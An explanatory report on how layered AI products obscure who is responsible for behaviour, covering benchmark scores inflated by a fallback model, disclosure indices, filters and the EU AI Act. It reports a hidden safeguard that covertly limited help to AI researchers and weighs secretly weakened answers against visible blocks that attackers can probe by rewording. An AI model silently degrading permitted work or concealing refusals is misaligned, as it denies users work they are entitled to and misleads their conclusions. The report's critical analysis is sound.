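On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second by one scoring method and 94th by the other. A safeguard kept some questions from reaching Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the 37.6-point gap between the two scores and make up about 40% of the correct answers in the higher one, which was published under Fable 5's name. The lower score doesn't measure Fable 5's scientific knowledge either, because the model never received the blocked questions.

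The choice of method barely changed the overall index, so a buyer who looked only at that number would have missed a problem that a biologist would have run into constantly.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another benchmarking company, counted all the fallback answers and ranked Fable 5 first. It recorded fallback in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic's figure of under 5% covered sessions in ordinary use, so the two figures don't conflict.

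Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, reports a separate score for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Its score was 22.0% when the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over were included. Separating the tasks gives the clearest view of Fable 5's own ability, but only on subjects that don't trigger its classifiers. It also takes work, because Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer.

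A block in the middle of a task is especially easy to mistake for the agent giving up. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that Fable 5.1 had typically run four commands before a mid-analysis block.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* argues that neither kind of score is satisfactory. A score measured without classifiers describes a product the public can't use, and a score measured with them may change whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers. That is a good reason to publish both scores, with the date and the method of counting fallbacks.

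### The safeguard that gave no notice

These testers could find out that a switch had happened, but Fable 5's safeguard on frontier AI development gave no such sign at launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Because Anthropic's methods included a light form of fine-tuning, some users could have received slightly different weights under the same product name.

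Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed this. If 0.03% of requests are affected, a random sample of 1,000 requests contains 0.3 affected requests on average. Someone who builds training software for large models would have encountered the safeguard far more often, and could reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at the subject.

Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype companies use to justify monopolistic behavior. Anthropic announced the day after launch that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff".

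In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. With a visible fallback, the researcher still doesn't get Fable 5's help, but knows that the reason is a safeguard, not the model's lack of skill.

### What sellers disclose about the whole product

Buyers depend heavily on what sellers publish, and sellers publish much more about models than about the products built on them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It looked for eight kinds of safety information about each and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The share missing was highest for agents sold to businesses, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat agents.

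Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Almost all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A buyer could therefore read hundreds of pages about the underlying model without finding any test of the agent with its tools and permissions.

HubSpot's Breeze, one of the business products, runs OpenAI models behind a separate protection layer called PurpleLlama. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tested the product's security, but gave no methods or results. Staufer and colleagues say that the platform and its business customer jointly produce such an agent, and that neither can fully see what the other contributes.

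The index measures disclosure, not safety. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and a blank entry means only that they found no public information. They gave the companies four weeks to make corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Part of this fall reflects a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. The group of companies had also changed. But scores also fell because some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before.

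Several of the indicators concern the layers around the model, including the system prompt, protections for outside developers, and a log of changes. A company earns the system prompt point by publishing the default prompt for just one of its distribution channels, so a customer who uses another channel may still not know what instructions the model receives.

IBM's results show how much the two kinds of disclosure can differ. The company scored 95 out of 100 for its Granite model, the highest score the transparency index has ever given. But in the agent index, IBM's watsonx was one of four agents that could act autonomously and had no documented way for a user to stop them.

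### The same model from different sellers

The filters around a model can also depend on who sells it. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure cloud service put its own content filter around OpenAI's models by default. The filter checked prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocked anything it rated medium severity or higher. A company that bought the same model directly from OpenAI had to call a separate moderation tool from its own software to get similar screening. Amazon's Bedrock offered a comparable filter, Guardrails, but customers had to set it up themselves.

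Suppose a company tests a support app on Azure and finds that it never gives dangerous answers about self-harm. The company might credit the model and move to OpenAI's API to save money, without noticing that it has lost Azure's filter. Conversely, if the filter blocks a distressed customer's message, the company may think the model is too cautious and replace it, when it could have adjusted the filter.

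Platforms for building agents often leave even more to the customer. Staufer and colleagues found that Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offered guardrails as optional modules and published little about any built-in protections. Two companies could build agents on the same platform with the same model and have very different safeguards.

### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

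Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The Act sets separate duties for the model's provider, the system's provider, and the organization that uses the system.

For example, a Belgian employer might screen job applicants with software that another firm built on Claude. Anthropic names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area. That subsidiary must therefore document the model and give the software firm enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. Providers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents.

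The software firm is the system provider. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so the firm must test the product, manage its risks, design it so people can oversee it, and give the employer instructions. The employer must follow those instructions and assign competent people to supervise the system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses.

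The Act divides duties between companies in ways that don't always match the layers. If the product wrongly blocks an applicant's answer, the cause could be Claude's training, a classifier on Anthropic's API or the software firm's own filter. The employer can't inspect any of these, and the software firm can inspect only its own filter. Neumann and Singh argue that audits need to examine how the components interact, partly to help establish who contributed to a problem and who should fix it.

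The Commission's 2025 guidelines also leave a gap for fine-tuning. A company that modifies a model generally becomes a model provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The fine-tuning on insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned would have used only a tiny fraction of that amount.

### Testing the explanations

These mistakes probably happen partly because a single name covers many configurations. Between June and August 2026, "Fable 5" referred to at least four. Anthropic launched it with the hidden safeguard, made that safeguard visible, added the new cybersecurity classifier, and then narrowed the biology classifier. A science score from June is therefore a poor guide to what a biologist would have got in September. Better names might not be enough, because Anthropic gave Fable and Mythos different names to reflect their different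 safeguards, and people still attributed a drop in Fable 5's score to a change in the model.

Buyers also rely on tests of configurations they won't receive. Anthropic decided case by case whether to test Mythos 5 without safeguards or Fable 5 with them, and it labeled the results. A drug company that chose Fable 5 in June because of Mythos 5's biology results would have received mostly Opus 4.8's answers. Careful readers could have avoided this mistake by checking the labels, but people can easily drop the labels when they copy a score into a comparison table.

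Unannounced changes make it nearly impossible to credit or blame the right layer. Besides the hidden safeguard, Goldman mentions complaints earlier in 2026 from developers who said unannounced changes to Claude Code had made it worse. A lack of notice can't explain the July episode, though, because Anthropic had announced the new classifier and described its likely effect on debugging before Fable 5 returned.

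Commercial incentives explain missing information better than they explain mistakes. Nine of the 30 products in the agent index had published capability results, often without safety results. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low transparency score but have little reason to seek a high one. A company may also prefer an explanation that protects its main product, as when xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on old instructions and not on the model. But the July mistake damaged Anthropic's reputation, so the company had a strong reason to correct it.

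The way people talk about these products may also contribute. "Claude refused" sounds like a decision by one person, even when a classifier stopped the request before Claude could answer. Anthropic writes that users experience its overly cautious classifier settings "as a model refusing". Staufer and colleagues warn that words such as "choose" and "pursue" can obscure how an AI system is built, though they use such words themselves as shorthand.

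There is little evidence on whether personal language causes the mistakes or merely reflects them. An experiment could show people the same blocked request with either "Claude declined to answer" or "a filter stopped this request", and ask what they would change. If the wording didn't affect their answers, personal language would be a minor problem.

The July episode suggests a more practical cause. Notices and logs recorded which model had answered, but the benchmark reduced the results to one number, which people shared. That would mislead readers whatever they called the product.

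### When the combined behavior is enough

Many users don't need to know any of this. On July 3, Saxton had Fable 5 sort 482 old emails. It finished in under 16 minutes without triggering a classifier. He checked the emails it had marked for deletion and found nothing to change, which was all he needed to know for that task. He advises buyers to judge the product end to end.

The cause matters more when the product fails. A developer who knows that a debugging request went to Opus 4.8 might reword it, add context, or apply for access to Mythos. If the developer thinks the model has become less capable, the natural response is to change suppliers.

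Developers also have a reason to keep some details of their safeguards secret. An attacker who can see each block can change the request and try again. If the system instead weakened its answers without saying so, the attacker would lose that signal and might waste days on instructions that don't work.

However, honest users would get the same bad instructions. A researcher might build an experiment on a deliberately weakened answer and publish a false result. Goldman quotes Anthropic's defense of the hidden safeguard, which is that enforcing the restriction would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. That is a reason to have the safeguard, but not to hide it.

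A developer can tell users that a safeguard has intervened while keeping its exact threshold and training examples secret. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers were hard to bypass even though testers could see when they were blocked. Secrecy may still help in some cases, but this result puts the burden on the developer to explain why a visible safeguard wouldn't be enough.

### What a buyer should ask

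A buyer should first ask which configuration produced each published score. The answer should include the model version, the date, the surface, the system prompt, the active classifiers, and how the tester counted fallbacks. The buyer can then ask about each layer.

| Layer | What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | What dangerous material did the developer remove, and can the product's search tool find it again? | Search can restore knowledge that the weights lack |
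| Fine-tuning | Has anyone fine-tuned the model since its published safety tests? | Even harmless training data can weaken refusals |
| System prompt | Who writes it, can we read it, and how will we learn of changes? | Fable 5 handled self-harm conversations much better with its claude.ai prompt |
| Classifiers | Which subjects do they cover on our route, and what happens to a flagged request? | The user may get a block, another model's answer, or no protection at all |
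| Scaffolding | What can the agent read, change or delete, and how can we stop it? | A limit in software still holds when the model makes a mistake |

A seller that builds on another company's model may not know all the answers, especially for the first two layers. The buyer can still run a fixed set of its own tasks through the exact product and route it plans to use, including harmless requests close to a blocked subject. The software should record which model answered each one. If the buyer repeats the test every month and after each announced change, it can tell whether a drop in quality coincides with more fallbacks or also affects tasks the original model completed without a fallback.
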